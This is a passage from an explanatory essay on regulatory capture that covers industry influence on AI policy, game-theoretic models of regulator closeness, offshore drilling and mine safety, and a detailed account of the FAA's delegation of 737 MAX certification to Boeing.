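Repeal is the right response to the barrier but not to the weakened safety rule. The alternative is to replace the regulator. France, like the United States, has tried this, replacing its medical products regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator.

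Less severe capture can be addressed with milder remedies. Moss and Carpenter's list includes independent experts, staff whose job is to argue against the agency's prevailing view, and White House review of what agencies fail to do as well as what they do. Reviewing inaction directly targets corrosive capture, since an agency can weaken a rule just by not enforcing it. But this would work only if the reviewers didn't lean toward deregulation themselves, and the Center for Progressive Reform accuses the White House reviewers of that bias.

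### What policy experts expected for AI

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues asked people who work on AI policy what industry wanted from that policy and how it tried to get it. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each: two with congressional staffers, one current and one former; five with academics and other researchers; and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe.

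A majority of the interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, though Wei and colleagues give no exact number. The interviewees' examples included exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and laws that put duties on businesses that use AI models instead of on the models' developers.

Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that companies were using it to keep rivals out. An economist said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. A think tank executive said that AI companies weren't seeking barriers yet because their products hadn't succeeded commercially, a reason that may no longer hold. But the former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the law to codify its existing practices so that competitors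 had to match them.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence it had. They named these channels as important:

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shape which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and meet policymakers | 13 |
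| Academic capture | Influence research through funding and computing resources | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
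| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Interviewees also mentioned personal relationships, advertising campaigns and influence over private auditors. They disagreed about how much it mattered that companies hire former officials.

In the interviewees' examples, companies mostly set the agenda against strict rules, though they could also set it in favour of them. Companies warned that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or offered their own safety policies as a model for the law. They also steered discussions into technical detail, where they know more than anyone else. The former staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

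The interviews are good evidence of what some informed people feared in early 2024, but much weaker evidence of how often companies push in each direction. Wei and colleagues chose interviewees for their expertise and availability, partly through referrals, and contacted nobody who worked at the time for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of channels of influence before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. They also left out influence that might benefit the public. The fourteen interviewees who didn't discuss competition hadn't necessarily rejected the entry-barrier theory.

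The interviewees could also say little about enforcement, because no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. A regulator can weaken a law at that stage without anyone voting on it.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in news reports. They sorted their 27 mechanisms under five headings: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over public debate and research. They drew 25 of their 100 articles at random from a pool that the team's experts had collected as relevant to AI regulation. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

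Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on, which left 249 instances. Discussion corrects oversights, but because the coders agreed so little at first, another team could easily have reached a very different total.

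The most common mechanisms involved public debate, evasion of the law or direct influence on policy. Birhane and colleagues also found arguments that they think serve to justify capture in 49 of the articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is needless red tape (15). Other arguments appealed to the national interest or to competitiveness.

Nearly all of these are arguments for less or later regulation, which fits the view that AI companies mostly want weaker rules. But people can make such arguments sincerely, and sometimes correctly. The "playing victim" mechanism covers public complaints about unfair rules, so a company with a justified complaint could add to the count.

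The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' pool but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. Moves between government and industry appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. Companies were presumably lobbying just as much when Reuters covered other topics, so these percentages reflect news coverage more than company behavior.

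The results do not show whether any mechanism was correlated with a regulatory outcome or caused one. They also can't establish intent, because coders recorded whether a mechanism appeared in an article and did not test what the company was trying to achieve. To show an effect, a researcher would have to compare the text of a rule before and after companies lobbied on it and find out who had asked for each change. Wagner and colleagues came much closer to this with air pollution rules, where the agency had kept drafts, comments and a record of who had been in contact with it.

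## The view that industry's part in oversight is necessary and often benign

Defenders of close contact between regulators and industry think it is necessary and often improves regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency's informal contacts with industry gave companies a chance to soften air pollution rules early, but the agency probably also learned through them what the plants emitted and what cleanup would cost.

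The more complex the industry and the more detailed the rules, the more a regulator has to know. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that this knowledge is usually spread across many companies and goes out of date as the industry changes. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, regulators therefore find it hard not to defer to the firms they oversee, even when nobody is corrupt. Groups other than AI companies would also try to sway an AI regulator. Schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies may all have something to lose from AI, and an agency that stopped listening to developers would still hear from these groups.

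### McCarty's model of a complex industry

The political scientist Nolan McCarty modeled the problem mathematically. His chapter *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013) starts from the debate after the financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the banks, and their opponents wanted the government to stay out. Congress chose a middle course, which left the banks mostly intact and gave regulators more power to monitor them. This approach works only if regulators can understand what they are monitoring.

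In a later version, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), the argument runs as follows:

1. A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm.
2. The firm knows much more than the agency about what different policies would do.
3. The agency can learn about this only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself.
4. The more complex the subject, the more the outcome favours the firm.
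5. If the agency's goals differ from the firm's, the firm fears that the agency will use its work against it, so it invests less in regulating itself.

An agency that wants only to serve the public can therefore end up with a rule that favours the firm. As Moss and Carpenter explain, such a rule may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

A rule can benefit the public even when the agency relies on the firm for information. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an activity brings benefits of 50 a year and, without regulation, causes harm of 80. The public loses 30 if the government does nothing and gets 0 if it bans the activity. If an agency that relies on the firm's information writes a rule that costs 5 and cuts the harm to 35, the public gains 50 − 35 − 5 = 10. An agency that knew as much as the firm could have cut the harm to 15 at the same cost, for a gain of 30.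 The public gains 20 less because the agency knows less than the firm, but the rule is still better than a ban or no regulation.

Now suppose the legislature creates a tougher agency and the firm responds by cutting back its safety research. The agency knows less, and the best rule it can write reduces the harm only to 60. The public loses 15, which is worse than a ban. As Wallach explains in his review, a legislature in McCarty's model may therefore prefer an agency that sympathizes with the firm.

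Wallach doubts two of the assumptions that produce these results: that anybody who spends enough can find out what a regulation would do, and that firms fully understand the social costs of their own behaviour. The second is particularly doubtful for AI. A regulator gains little by deferring to a developer that doesn't know what its own model can do.

Lawmakers also have some control over how much a regulator knows. Moss and Carpenter point out that American drug regulation overcomes the regulator's ignorance by producing information itself. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to run trials and give the results to the agency. A legislature could make similar demands of AI developers, so it isn't limited to a ban, no rule, or a rule based on whatever the companies volunteer.

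### Reiss on the benefits of a close relationship

In *The Benefits of Capture*, the legal scholar Reiss (2012) argues that calling a close relationship between a regulator and industry "capture" ends the discussion too early. She uses the word to mean intentional influence by industry, whether or not it harms the public, so some of what she defends would not be capture under the three-part test. She argues that companies give more information to a regulator they trust, and that rules work better when companies comply willingly. She wants researchers to find out when closeness helps and when it does harm.

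Her main example is a set of reporting programmes at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees American air safety. Since 1975, the agency has promised not to punish airlines and their staff for safety problems they report, with exceptions such as criminal behaviour. In 2001 it also promised not to release the reports under freedom of information law. The programmes produced about 900,000 reports in exchange for terms that look generous to the airlines. Congress's audit office said nobody could get such data any other way, and another researcher, Russell Mills, found a connection between the reports and the FAA's later safety orders.

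Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1960s, but Reiss accepts that she can't credit the reporting programmes for this, because many other things changed too. The official defence of the FAA's delegation to Boeing and the case for letting nuclear operators police themselves also rely on industry's superior knowledge. Unlike delegation, though, voluntary reporting gives the FAA information without transferring any of its power to approve aircraft.

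The same agency also provides a bad example. In 2007, many Southwest Airlines planes violated an FAA safety order, and some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had raised the problem as early as 2003, but the FAA official overseeing the airline's maintenance was close to its senior managers. FAA staff let the planes fly and warned Southwest of upcoming inspections.

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite used game theory to explain how some sympathy for a firm could help the public. A firm can obey the spirit of a law or evade it, and an agency can enforce flexibly or punish every technical violation. In this invented version, the numbers are what the firm and the public gain:

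| | Agency is flexible | Agency punishes every violation |
|---|---|---|
| Firm obeys the spirit of the law | Firm 6, public 6 | Firm 0, public 7 |
| Firm evades the law | Firm 8, public 0 | Firm 2, public 2 |

Suppose the firm chooses first and knows how the agency will respond. An agency that cares only about the public always punishes, because punishing gives the public 7 instead of 6 if the firm complies and 2 instead of 0 if it evades the law. The firm expects punishment either way, so it evades and gets 2 instead of 0. The public also gets 2.

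If the agency counts the firm's gains at a quarter of their value, it does better by being flexible with a firm that obeys (6 + 1.5 = 7.5, against 7 for punishing). It still does better by punishing a firm that evades (2 + 0.5 = 2.5, against 2 for being flexible). The firm therefore has a reason to obey, and the firm and the public each get 6.

But if the agency counts the firm's gains at half their value, it values flexibility at 4 and punishment at 3 when the firm evades the law, so it prefers to be flexible even then. The firm then evades the law and gets 8, and the public gets nothing. In this example, a little sympathy for the firm triples the public's gain, but a little more eliminates it, so the agency's closeness to the firm matters a lot.

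Evidence from real regulators is thinner. Reiss describes a study of Australian nursing homes in which Toni Makkai and Braithwaite treated sympathy for the industry, identification with it, and soft enforcement as separate. They found little evidence that inspectors who came from the industry, or later moved to it, were more captured, and the effects they found were weak. This is somewhat reassuring about hiring from industry, though an AI company can offer an official far more than a nursing home can.

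### Offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill

The Minerals Management Service, the former offshore drilling regulator, looked at first glance like "perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history", as Christopher Carrigan put it in *Captured by Disaster?* (2014). In 2008, government investigators reported that nine of its employees had accepted many gifts from industry and that two of the nine had sexual relationships with industry contacts. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil.

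However, the 2008 scandal had little to do with drilling safety. It centred on roughly 50 of the agency's 1,600 people, who handled payments that companies made in oil and gas instead of cash. This doesn't clear the rest of the agency, and Carpenter and Moss cite a press report of a separate investigation into fraternizing at its Louisiana office.

Politicians had meanwhile lost interest in regulating offshore drilling. In a later chapter, *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan counted the congressional hearings at which the agency's staff testified. From 1982 to 1995, 22 of 77 hearings dealt substantially with regulation. From 1996 to 2009, only one of 41 did, and it was mainly about drilling on land. The laws Congress passed in the second period mostly encouraged exploration or raised revenue. A 2006 law, for example, required the agency to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year, most of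 them previously closed to drilling.

Voters had moved in the same direction. In a 1990 Gallup poll, Americans put environmental protection ahead of economic growth by almost four to one, but by early 2010 growth was 15 percentage points ahead. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

These figures make it harder to argue that oil companies got the agency to defy elected politicians. They are weaker evidence that the companies had little influence, because the companies may have helped persuade the politicians. People who want more drilling also don't necessarily want less inspection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) still treats the industry's long exploitation of a weak regulator as a factor in the disaster.

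The right remedy depends on the cause. Carrigan found that breaking up the agency after the spill did little to change how its staff worked together. By March 2011 the public again preferred energy production to environmental protection, by nine points. If voters and Congress wanted more production, a new agency would face much the same pressure as the old one.

### Mine safety

In *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture* (2014), Gordon and Hafer likewise looked to politicians as well as the industry to explain how strictly the government enforced coal mine safety rules.

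The New Republic's *Upper Big Branch Officials Are Facing Criminal Charges* summarized a 2011 version of this research. The mine safety agency did not significantly change its behaviour after a disaster that got little publicity because it happened shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The agency did change after the widely publicized Sago disaster in 2006, under President Bush, and after the 2010 Upper Big Branch mine explosion, which killed 29 people, under President Obama. It penalized more violations both times, but proposed a higher average penalty only under Obama. The researchers acknowledged that Upper Big Branch was deadlier than any accident of the Bush years, so a Bush-era agency might have responded just as strongly to it.

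None of this rules out influence by the mining companies. Shcherbakova (2021), in *Mining for Favors*, estimated that lobbying cut a mining firm's costs for breaking safety rules by about 30 percent, or $26,700 a quarter, while its death rate rose by 40 percent. Simply comparing firms that lobby on safety with those that don't would have been misleading, because the firms that lobby get more inspections and higher fines. Shcherbakova therefore used the fact that firms are more likely to lobby when a member of Congress from their state sits on a committee that oversees workplace safety. The seat shouldn't otherwise affect what happens in a mine.

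This is better evidence of industry influence than most claims of capture offer, but it isn't conclusive. A committee seat raised a firm's chance of lobbying by only about two percentage points, and deaths are rare, so the estimate for deaths could be well off. The estimate would also be wrong if committee members helped local mines without any lobbying, which Shcherbakova thinks unlikely. Even if the estimate is right, Gordon and Hafer can also be right, since enforcement can respond to both presidents and lobbyists.

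### Why AI companies wrote safety frameworks first

AI companies made a similar case when they began publishing safety frameworks in 2023. A developer has access to a new model before anyone else and employs the people who know most about it, so it can start testing for dangerous capabilities without waiting for a legislature. Anthropic called its first framework, published that September, an early iteration and said the pace of AI would require rapid changes. OpenAI called its framework, published in December, a living document.

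The companies also presented the frameworks as a step toward regulation. Amodei told the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023 that the frameworks were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He expected companies to learn from using them and hoped governments would turn the best parts into testing and auditing requirements.

This argument is reasonable. If a legislature had set detailed tests in 2023, it would probably have chosen some bad ones. California later made the frameworks compulsory, though it did not decide how strict they should be.

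Shcherbakova notes that some companies also regulate themselves to prevent formal regulation. A framework written for that purpose could look identical to one written as a prototype. How the company responds when a legislature proposes to make the framework binding is better evidence of its purpose. Because companies can revise their frameworks quickly, they can also weaken commitments that become inconvenient, so the case for frameworks depends heavily on what companies later did with them.

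### What would count against this view

The argument for regulators working closely with industry depends on their being able to check what companies tell them. Reiss recounts that after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Interior Department's acting inspector general told Congress that the drilling regulator was "heavily reliant on industry to document and accurately report" on its operations. An agency in that position can't tell a careful company from a careless one with good paperwork. At Southwest, the FAA had inspectors who could find the cracks, but warning an airline before an inspection gives it time to hide problems.

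Concealment by the firm would be even stronger evidence. In McCarty's model, the firm gains an advantage just by knowing more than the agency. If a company hides a dangerous test result to get a weaker rule, it increases that advantage on purpose, which meets the three-part test's requirements of action and intent.

Shapiro (2012, *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*) would go further and presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the safety policies that industry proposes. That seems too strong, since the industry's proposals may have been the best available. But consistent agreement is a good reason to examine how the agency reached its decisions. For AI, an investigator could ask whether the regulator had ever rejected a developer's conclusion about a model, and whether outsiders had reproduced the developer's test results. If neither had happened, the regulator's agreement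 would be poor evidence that the model was safe, because the regulator would probably have agreed with a dishonest developer too.

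## How the FAA's delegation to Boeing worked and failed

In March 2017 the FAA certified Boeing's new airliner, the 737 MAX, as safe. Boeing employees had done most of the checking, and the agency did not fully understand software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. That software contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board.

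The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation. It calls the FAA's weak oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". The committee's Democratic staff wrote it without the Republicans, but they drew heavily on Boeing's internal emails and presentations. Those documents support the report's account of what Boeing knew, but they are not enough to establish regulatory capture.

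### Who checked the plane

The FAA has delegated approval work for more than 50 years, and aviation regulators in other countries do it too. Its arrangement with Boeing is called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA created the programme in 2005, and Boeing joined in 2009. While the FAA was certifying the MAX, it worked like this:

1. Boeing designed the plane and had to show that the design met federal safety rules.
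2. The FAA decided which checks to keep and which to delegate. It was supposed to keep anything new or critical to safety and delegate well-understood, low-risk designs.
3. Boeing chose the employees who did the delegated work, known as authorized representatives, with little FAA involvement. It had about 1,500 of them, and it paid and supervised them.
4. The representatives inspected and tested the design and decided, on the FAA's behalf, whether it complied.
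5. The FAA reviewed their work, in theory concentrating on the biggest risks, and issued a type certificate, which approves the design.
6. Each finished plane then needed its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual plane is safe to operate. Boeing's representatives could issue these as well.

Under the older system, many of the people who did this work were also company employees, so the conflict of interest was not new. But the FAA appointed them individually, and each dealt regularly with the FAA official overseeing their work. ODA put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA, partly because FAA specialists were getting so many enquiries. An international review commissioned by the FAA found that this kept representatives from raising concerns freely. An engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that designees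 used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff. Of these, 24 were engineers, about one for every 60 representatives, and they also had certification work of their own. In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who answered had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA already knew about the conflict of interest. Its 2015 settlement of 13 enforcement cases with Boeing required the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA unit to stop advocating for the company.

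The FAA also delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. An agency can reasonably hand over a task once it understands the design, but the FAA handed over safety documents it had originally kept for itself, on new flight-control software it didn't understand.

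### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down when the plane was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. The plane had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to counter it, as happened on both flights.

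Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS from attracting attention. It was telling airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. Under a 2011 contract, it would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes, with an option on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million for Southwest alone.

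In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the House committee found no evidence that they or anyone else at Boeing told the FAA. Boeing said no rule required it to report the result.

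In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. They warned in their minutes that emphasizing a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed with the plan. The plan seems to have worked, as AIN (2020), an aviation news service, reported that Boeing presented MCAS as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions, and that the FAA concentrated on the engines, spoilers and landing gear instead.

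In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail surface at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing also did not redo its analysis of MCAS failures to account for the added power.

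The FAA is partly to blame for what it didn't know. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported that the agency's test pilots knew Boeing had expanded MCAS, but few others at the agency did. The FAA relied on Boeing to point out significant changes, but Boeing did not submit certification documents on this one, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved training pilots without a simulator, using a computer course it estimated would take about two hours.

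By then, Boeing's representatives, whose job was to act for the FAA, had noticed the danger. One asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation. Colleagues discounted these concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA, because nothing required it. These problems were the main causes of the crashes, the first of which happened more than two years later.

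### Between the two crashes

In December 2018, six weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the MAX fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

The decision looks terrible in hindsight, but an official who expected a fix within months could have thought there was time. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over, say, 30 years, there would be one every two years, and the risk would have been lower at first because few MAXs were in service. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came three months after the estimate. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

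HSToday, a security news site, reports that a government watchdog later found, with some reservations, that the FAA's steps after the accidents were consistent with its usual process for assessing risk. If so, the process itself allowed far too much risk. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House investigators in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

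### When FAA managers sided with Boeing

Several career FAA officials said managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. The House committee named two cases, one involving the rudder cable on the MAX and the other involving lightning protection on Boeing's 787. In both, the experts thought the design was potentially unsafe and broke FAA rules. Neither case involved MCAS, but both matter to the question of capture because the managers had heard the experts' objections.

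Boeing also got an exception to a rule on cockpit alerts. Since 1982, newly designed airliners have commonly had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that installing one on the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. Such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion on both flights.

Between October 2019 and February 2020, a contractor surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff. Of those who responded, 49 percent believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43 percent did not think it delegated certification work appropriately. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 54 percent had doubts about delegation, and 56 percent thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee suggested that the FAA was badly outmatched in meetings with Boeing.

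Only 25 percent of the 7,147 staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. Among respondents, 69 percent felt comfortable reporting safety problems and 71 percent thought their immediate manager supported safety. Their distrust was mainly of senior leaders. Any cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the industry's outlook, was therefore probably near the top of the FAA rather than throughout the agency.

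### The defence of delegation

In January 2020 a special committee that the Secretary of Transportation set up after the crashes defended the delegation system. In a passage that the House committee quotes, it stressed that the manufacturer must always show that a plane complies and that the FAA is responsible for finding that it does, whether FAA staff or designees do the work. This is a fair description of the law, but the FAA can't exercise that responsibility if the designees don't tell it what they have found.

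The FAA's defenders could also cite an excellent safety record. Its acting head, Dan Elwell, told an audience of foreign regulators in May 2019 that there had been one fatality in ten years and 90 million flights. That figure covers only American airlines, so it leaves out both MAX crashes. Many of the planes on those flights also had designs the FAA approved before ODA existed.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog, published its main report on the MAX's certification in February 2021. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, which makes it harder to argue that Boeing got the MAX approved through special favours. But this reflects poorly on the process, because the Inspector General also found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's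 ODA structure did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough.

The FAA accepted all 14 of the Inspector General's recommendations. Two are still listed as open, and both concern weaknesses that helped MCAS get approved. One is to update the rule on changes to existing designs so that it deals properly with new technology. The other is to improve procedures in the FAA group that evaluates pilot training, including how it documents approvals.

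The best argument for delegation is that a company's engineers know more about its planes than a regulator could. The MAX case partly supports this, since Boeing's people spotted the problem first. Without delegates at Boeing, the FAA might have known even less. But delegation only helps if the delegates are free to report bad news to the agency and have a duty to do so.

### Repairs and the return of Boeing's authority

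Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer picks for its ODA unit, which partly restores the older system. It also allows larger penalties for companies that put undue pressure on the unit's members. Earlier penalties were small. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a $1.21 million settlement of two cases in which the FAA alleged such pressure. That is less than 1 percent of what simulator training would have cost Boeing under the Southwest contract.

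The act also created an expert panel, which read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. Its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (FAA, February 2024), made 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The panel found that Boeing's reorganization of its ODA unit had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against representatives through their pay or by ranking them higher for furlough. The FAA announced in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it agreed with every recommendation.

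A few weeks before the panel reported, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing, so this was a mistake in building one plane rather than a design flaw like MCAS.

The FAA certifies designs and finished planes separately, and a check on one can miss problems with the other. An inspector could have confirmed that a new MAX matched its approved design, even though that design included the dangerous version of MCAS. The design also included a cockpit alert to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of MAXs. Boeing found out in 2017 and kept delivering the planes. An authorized representative consented to its plan to delay the fix until 2020.

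After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for finished MAXs, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. Boeing kept the rest of its ODA, which includes work on approving designs. The Alaska Airlines plane was about two months old, so the FAA, not Boeing, would have issued its certificate, and the missing bolts still went unnoticed. Later in 2024, the Inspector General found that the FAA's audits were "not comprehensive enough" to identify key problems on Boeing's production line, according to Reuters' *US watchdog criticizes FAA oversight of Boeing production*.

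The FAA (2025) began to return this authority on September 29, when it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAXs and 787s. Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) gave Boeing back the authority for all planes of both types from July 20. It said production quality had been comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates.

Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test this, because the same factories were building the planes throughout. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and similar findings could also mean that both sets of inspectors missed the same faults. The trial also didn't test whether Boeing's representatives would now report a dangerous design. The FAA says it will use the time it saves to inspect earlier stages of production, where an inspector might see missing bolts. That seems a better use of inspectors than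 signing certificates, if the FAA has enough of them.

Oversight of the factories is still in question. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that Boeing had paid a penalty for production and safety violations on the 737. In November the Inspector General opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, citing the Alaska Airlines blowout as one reason, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

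### Whether this was capture

The three-part test first requires an account of the public interest, which is easier to give here than in most cases. Congress required the FAA to certify only planes that meet minimum safety standards, and FAA policy was to review new and safety-critical designs itself. Whether the other two parts are met depends on the decision in question.

| FAA decision | Did it move away from safety? | Did Boeing seek it? | Did Boeing plausibly cause it? |
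|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator training for the MAX | Yes | Yes, as its emails show | Yes, largely by withholding information |
| Overruling experts on the rudder cable and lightning protection | Yes, if the experts were right | Yes, according to FAA officials | Probably, but the managers' reasons are unclear |
| Exception from the rule on cockpit alerts | Arguably | Yes, openly | Yes |
| Delegating most of the MAX's certification | Yes, at least for MCAS | Industry wanted more delegation | Unclear |
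| Letting the MAX fly after the first crash | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

The training decision comes closest to meeting the whole test, but the FAA made it partly because Boeing had withheld information from it. The concealment is evidence of Boeing's intent, but it doesn't show that the FAA was inclined to serve Boeing, because the agency might have decided quite differently had it known the facts. The overruled experts are better evidence that Boeing had captured part of the FAA, because managers there knew the facts and sided with the company anyway. Better disclosure rules would help a deceived agency a great deal, but they would do little when managers already know the facts.

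Some of the delegation was due to understaffing rather than capture. An office with 24 engineers could not have checked much of the MAX on its own, whatever its attitude to Boeing. The FAA is short of staff elsewhere too. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources 'Insufficient' to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reports that the Inspector General found too few inspectors to oversee maintenance at United Airlines.

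Congress itself authorized delegation by law, and in 2012 it told the FAA to work with industry on problems with certification. The FAA set up a committee, co-chaired by Bahrami and a Boeing ODA adviser, and responded to its recommendations partly by expanding ODA. Boeing clearly influenced this policy, but at the invitation of elected politicians, and the House committee did not show that the FAA would have delegated less without that influence. In February 2017, the FAA's unions warned that a planned reorganization would cut engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60 percent. They may well have been right, but the reorganization took effect after the FAA had approved the MAX, so it can't explain the failure to catch MCAS.

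There is less evidence about the months between the crashes. In January 2019 a senior Boeing executive emailed Bahrami to arrange a call about Lion Air, and he agreed to talk the next day. Bahrami later said he could not recall any conversation with Boeing about the MAX in that period, and investigators could not establish whether the call took place. Even if it did, the FAA had other reasons to wait for the software fix.

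Carpenter and Moss's definition also requires that industry redirect regulation "consistently or repeatedly". The two overruled decisions and the training decision are some evidence of this. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff also found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

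The Boeing case is a stronger example of corrosive capture than the bank regulators' rulings on state mortgage laws, because there is much more evidence of what the company did and wanted. The main unknown is why FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts. If they had sound technical reasons, these were ordinary professional disagreements, but if they mainly wanted to keep Boeing's costs down or its schedule on track, the House committee was right to call it capture, at least for those decisions.

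## Standards written by the industries they govern

Boeing's employees checked the 737 MAX against rules that the government had written. In some industries, companies write the rules too, usually through a trade association or standards committee. They can then set a weak standard without lobbying anyone. But they may write a better standard than a government would, because their engineers know what tends to go wrong. Chemical makers, banks and nuclear operators have tried versions of this, with very different results, and the European Union is now trying it with AI.

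### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other accidents followed, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careless firms also damaged the reputation of careful ones. In October 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

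The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered how companies managed pollution, not how much they emitted. Under one code, companies were to make an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but no amount was set, so a company could in theory have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. A board member described the association's approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

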